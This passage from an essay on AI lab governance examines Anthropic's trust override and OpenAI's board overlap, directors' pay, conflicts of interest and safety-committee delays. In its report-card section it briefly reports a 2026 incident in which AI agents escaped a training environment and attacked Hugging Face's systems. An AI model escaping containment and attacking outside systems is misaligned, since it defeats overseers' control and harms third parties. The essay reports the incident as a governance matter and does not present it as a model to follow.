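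But the people who can overrule the trustees have far more money at stake than anyone on the safety and risk committee. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but would still lose about $400 million on the rest. Employees also own shares, and their votes grow with the amount they have promised to charity, so a delay that lowered the share price would also leave less money for the causes they chose. They would have a formal vote as well as the informal power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023 to help reinstate Sam Altman.

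An override can also affect trustees' choices without being used. Trustees who know they could lose their powers may avoid electing a director the founders would strongly oppose, and outsiders would see only a series of acceptable appointments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock market listing to put more pressure on this unusual structure, and the pressure would be greatest just after a costly decision.

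Anthropic could keep the override but make it harder to use out of anger, by requiring six months between the vote and any change to the trust and letting the trustees publish their objections in the meantime. Most disputes over a single model would end in that time. The delay would also leave a bad trust in place for six more months, but that seems tolerable given how slowly the trust's powers work.

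The founders' special share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, and the employees' special shares disappear with it. The trust's share has no expiry date. The trustees should therefore become more powerful as the founders leave, which will make it more important who sets their fee and whether one-year terms make them too cautious.

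## OpenAI: a charity's directors overseeing a company it partly owns

OpenAI once limited its directors' financial stakes more strictly than Anthropic does today. It no longer appears to have such a rule, and the members of its safety committee now sit on the board of a charity that owns about a quarter of the company.

### The 2019 limit on directors' stakes

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created a for-profit partnership to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the partnership. OpenAI (2019) announced that "only a minority of board members" could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, such as those about payouts.

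The board then had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were employees. If all three had stakes, the five outsiders alone would have decided any such conflict, which would surely have included a vote on delaying a lucrative model.

The rule covered stakes in the partnership but not in OpenAI's suppliers or customers. Reid Hoffman, one of the five outsiders, had a charitable foundation that invested in the partnership, and it's unclear whether the rule counted that as a stake.

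The rule may have become stricter by November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that no board member could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, though this may have been a loose description of the 2019 rule.

The terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 don't include the limit on directors' stakes. Instead, they require directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. This replaces a rule about who may vote, which outsiders could check against a list of shareholdings. The new rule is much harder to enforce because outsiders can't check whether a director was thinking about the share price. OpenAI may still limit stakes in its internal policies, but it doesn't appear to have published such a limit.

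### November 2023: directors with little money at stake

In November 2023, directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were outsiders, and the tax filings summarized in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show they received no pay that year. If they also had no stakes, as Fortune's account implies, they had no fees or shares to lose by voting against the chief executive.

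Sutskever, by contrast, was OpenAI's chief scientist and earned $300,000 that year, and Fortune (2024) notes that the filing leaves out any equity pay. Most, but not all, of the directors who voted therefore had no financial interest.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make engineers stay or investors keep supplying money. According to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, Altman returned because of Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Employees also owned part of the business.

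Money was probably not the staff's only motive, since many threatened to leave for Microsoft, and their leaving could have made their shares worth far less. Loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board had explained must have mattered too.

Directors with no financial interest can therefore still lose to people who have one. But the episode doesn't show that unpaid directors make better decisions, or that directors with shares would have kept Altman. It is also a poor guide to what would happen if a safety committee delayed a model. A two-month delay leaves the chief executive in place and costs the staff much less, so they have less reason to revolt. This may help explain why Zico Kolter's committee, by his account, met no pushback over its delays.

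### Two boards with nearly the same members

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the partnership with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. The foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from special Class N shares, not from the size of its stake.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. If the Foundation's board considered removing a company director, most of those voting would be judging themselves or a colleague they work with on both boards.

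Shared directors have the advantage of seeing the company's plans directly, while a separate charity board might know only what management chose to tell it. But OpenAI already lets Kolter, who serves only on the charity's board, attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and receive the same information as its directors. It could extend these rights to the rest of the charity's board and appoint more people who serve only there.

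The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the charity's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified about two formal delays, which are some evidence that it has. But those delays came from a committee led by someone outside the company's board, so they support having separate directors more than shared ones.

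### What the attorneys general required

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the memorandum with the California Attorney General set out similar safety conditions. Neither document limits what directors may earn or which shares they may own.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Most company directors must have no tie that could compromise their judgment | The company's own board decides who qualifies |
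| Conflicts of interest | "Robust" policies | What the policies contain |
| Separate directors | At least two charity directors, including the safety committee's chair, stay off the company's board | All the others may serve on both |
| Training | Yearly training for shared directors on their duties to each board | The company's compliance chief helps provide it |
| Resources | The company gives the charity the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | No set budget for the safety committee |
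| Directors' pay | Nothing | Amount, form, and who sets it |

The conditions do more to protect the committee's powers. The company and the charity agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions, and to send California any important amendments. The charity must also warn the state before materially changing the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over the memorandum.

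The directors who dismissed Altman had no comparable agreement. If investors demanded a weaker committee after a costly delay, California would receive notice before the change took effect. But notice doesn't give the state a veto, and the conditions don't protect the committee's members from removal. Delaware's statement names Kolter only as the initial chair, without a fixed term. The nine shared directors could presumably replace him with someone more lenient without changing the committee's formal powers.

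Even so, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a "substantial improvement" over OpenAI's original proposal, though the coalition still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission.

### What OpenAI's directors earn

For most of OpenAI's history, nearly all its outside directors worked for nothing. The filings summarized by ProPublica show when that changed:

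| Year | Pay of outside directors |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | None |
| 2020 | $200,000 for Shivon Zilis, nothing for the others |
| 2021 | $100,000 for Zilis and $67,433 for Will Hurd, nothing for the others |
| 2022 | $75,000 each for Zilis and Hurd, nothing for the others |
| 2023 | None |
| 2024 | Between $53,494 and $143,702 each |

It's unclear why OpenAI paid Zilis and Hurd but not their colleagues. They may have done other work for it.

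In 2024 all eight outside directors received pay, totaling about $971,000. The charity's tax filing for that year, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists $140,000 each for D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Bret Taylor, the board's chair. Kolter received the least, $53,494, but he joined in August, so his yearly rate would have been about $134,000.

All of this money came from "related organizations", presumably the businesses that the charity controls, and none from the charity itself. So the safety committee's members were paid by the company they oversee. This arrangement made some sense in 2024, when the charity had only about $14 million. It now has assets worth more than $160 billion and could pay reasonable fees itself. It would have to sell a few shares to do so, but management would then have no influence over the payments.

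The filing puts each outside director's work at five hours a week, which is probably a rough estimate. At that rate, $140,000 comes to about $540 an hour. This is less than half the average hourly pay of directors at large US companies, though it could still be a large part of an academic's income. If dissent raised the risk of losing the seat by 20 percentage points with three years left to serve, its expected cost in lost fees would be:

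*$140,000 × 3 × 20% = $84,000*

Five hours a week may be a bigger problem than the fee. That is about 260 hours a year for all of a director's work, including matters unrelated to safety. A committee member who spent 50 hours on each of six major releases would need 300 hours for those alone.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced what it pays its directors now, or whether they receive or own shares. The charity's filing for 2025 should list that year's fees, since the form requires them, but it may not show their equity.

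If directors still earn $140,000 in cash and own no shares, a delay that cut the company's value by 10% would cost them nothing directly. If OpenAI had instead adopted Anthropic's $325,000 yearly stock award, a director with two years of awards would lose $65,000. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth, so they can't judge how much financial pressure the directors are under.

A stock market listing would probably settle the question, as Anthropic's did, because a prospectus must describe directors' pay and holdings. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027. The company could publish the same information now at almost no cost.

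### The charity's own interest in the company's value

A Foundation director who owns no shares still helps to run a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A 10% fall in the company's value would reduce the equity alone by:

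*$140.2 billion × 10% = about $14 billion*

That is 14 times the $1 billion minimum that the Foundation said it would invest in 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation has pledged $25 billion in all for health and for making society more resilient to AI. The prospect of losing $14 billion could influence a director much as Anthropic's charitable fund could influence Buddy Shah, who chairs the company's trust.

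Taylor presents the connection as an advantage, arguing in an announcement quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the model aligns the company's commercial success with charitable impact. His argument is reasonable for most decisions, since a profitable company will pay for more medical research than a failing one, but it fails when the most profitable choice is also dangerous.

OpenAI's agreement with California covers this case in principle, because the Foundation is one of the stockholders whose financial interests directors must ignore. But a director could reason that money for medical research also benefits humanity, and so serves the mission. A clearer rule would require directors to ignore the value of the Foundation's stake whenever they make a safety decision.

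The Foundation could also own less of the company. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of critics, wants it to diversify in case the AI boom collapses. Diversifying would also reduce the conflict of interest, because a Foundation that had sold half its equity would lose $7 billion in the example instead of $14 billion. It could apparently still control the company as long as it kept its Class N shares. The main drawbacks are that very large sales might push down the share price and that the charity would miss any later gains on the equity it had sold.

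Directors who own no shares and depend on no grant can still face pressure from the organization's finances. According to Business Standard, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business. The nonprofit's directors then had to negotiate the restructuring knowing that the investment could become debt if they refused.

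### Directors' outside businesses

Several directors have interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the California memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been discussing power sales to OpenAI. His stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

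The 2019 limit would not have covered any of these holdings, because it applied only to stakes in OpenAI's own partnership. The current independence test could cover them, but it depends on the board's judgment. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors.

These interests affect some decisions more than others. D'Angelo's Cerebras shares create an obvious conflict when the board votes on buying chips. Their effect on safety decisions is weaker. Delaying a model's release by two months wouldn't cancel a signed contract, but if OpenAI grew more slowly, it might order fewer chips later. This matters because D'Angelo was an original member of the safety committee. Sierra might benefit more directly from the early release of a better model.

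The Report Card calls these deals "self-dealing". But a director who owns part of a supplier may not have voted on its contract, and recusal would be a reasonable safeguard if the directors with stakes really stayed out of the negotiations. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business interests before any listing.

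OpenAI's formal statements only partly answer the criticism. In its 2024 tax filing, the charity reported that it had a written conflict of interest policy, required directors to disclose their interests every year, and consistently enforced the policy. It also reported no business dealings of its own with its directors or with companies in which they had a controlling stake of at least 35%. That last statement does not cover the later Cerebras contract or, in general, the for-profit company's deals with businesses in which directors own smaller stakes.

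OpenAI defended its restructuring more directly in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), where it told California that a petition by nonprofits and labor leaders contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The letter is from May 2025, several months before the Cerebras contract.

Christiano's possible conflicts come mainly from his earlier work in the field, including as an Anthropic trustee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. Someone with these views seems unlikely to approve a model just to please management.

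But Christiano's statement doesn't mention his pay, whether he owns shares in any AI company, or which decisions he will recuse himself from. Recusals would matter more for him than for most directors, since each one would deprive the committee of a technical expert. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. Publishing its members' holdings and recusals would be a simple way for the committee to apply this standard to itself.

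### The critics' report card and GPT-6.1 Astra

The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It notes that Christiano was appointed only about six weeks before the deadline for adding another director who served only the charity. It also criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams over roughly two years and for a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

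Some of its criticism goes too far. It claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly, but the text promises only that the company will give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs. It also says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, although OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds only weeks earlier.

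Management appears to have made the decision to hold the model back. CBS News reported it as the company's own choice, and the public explanation came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, rather than from Kolter's committee. The committee may have influenced the decision privately, but there is no public sign that it ordered it.

The shelving is therefore evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it reveals little about whether the overseers would stand up to those managers. Even managers who cared only about profit might have made the same choice, because at the time California was already investigating the Hugging Face incident, and releasing another unreliable model could have been very expensive.

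The two delays that the committee formally requested would be better evidence, especially if managers had wanted to go ahead. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that the public lacks details about when and why the committee used its power. Publishing those details a few months after each release would let outsiders judge how firmly the committee acted.
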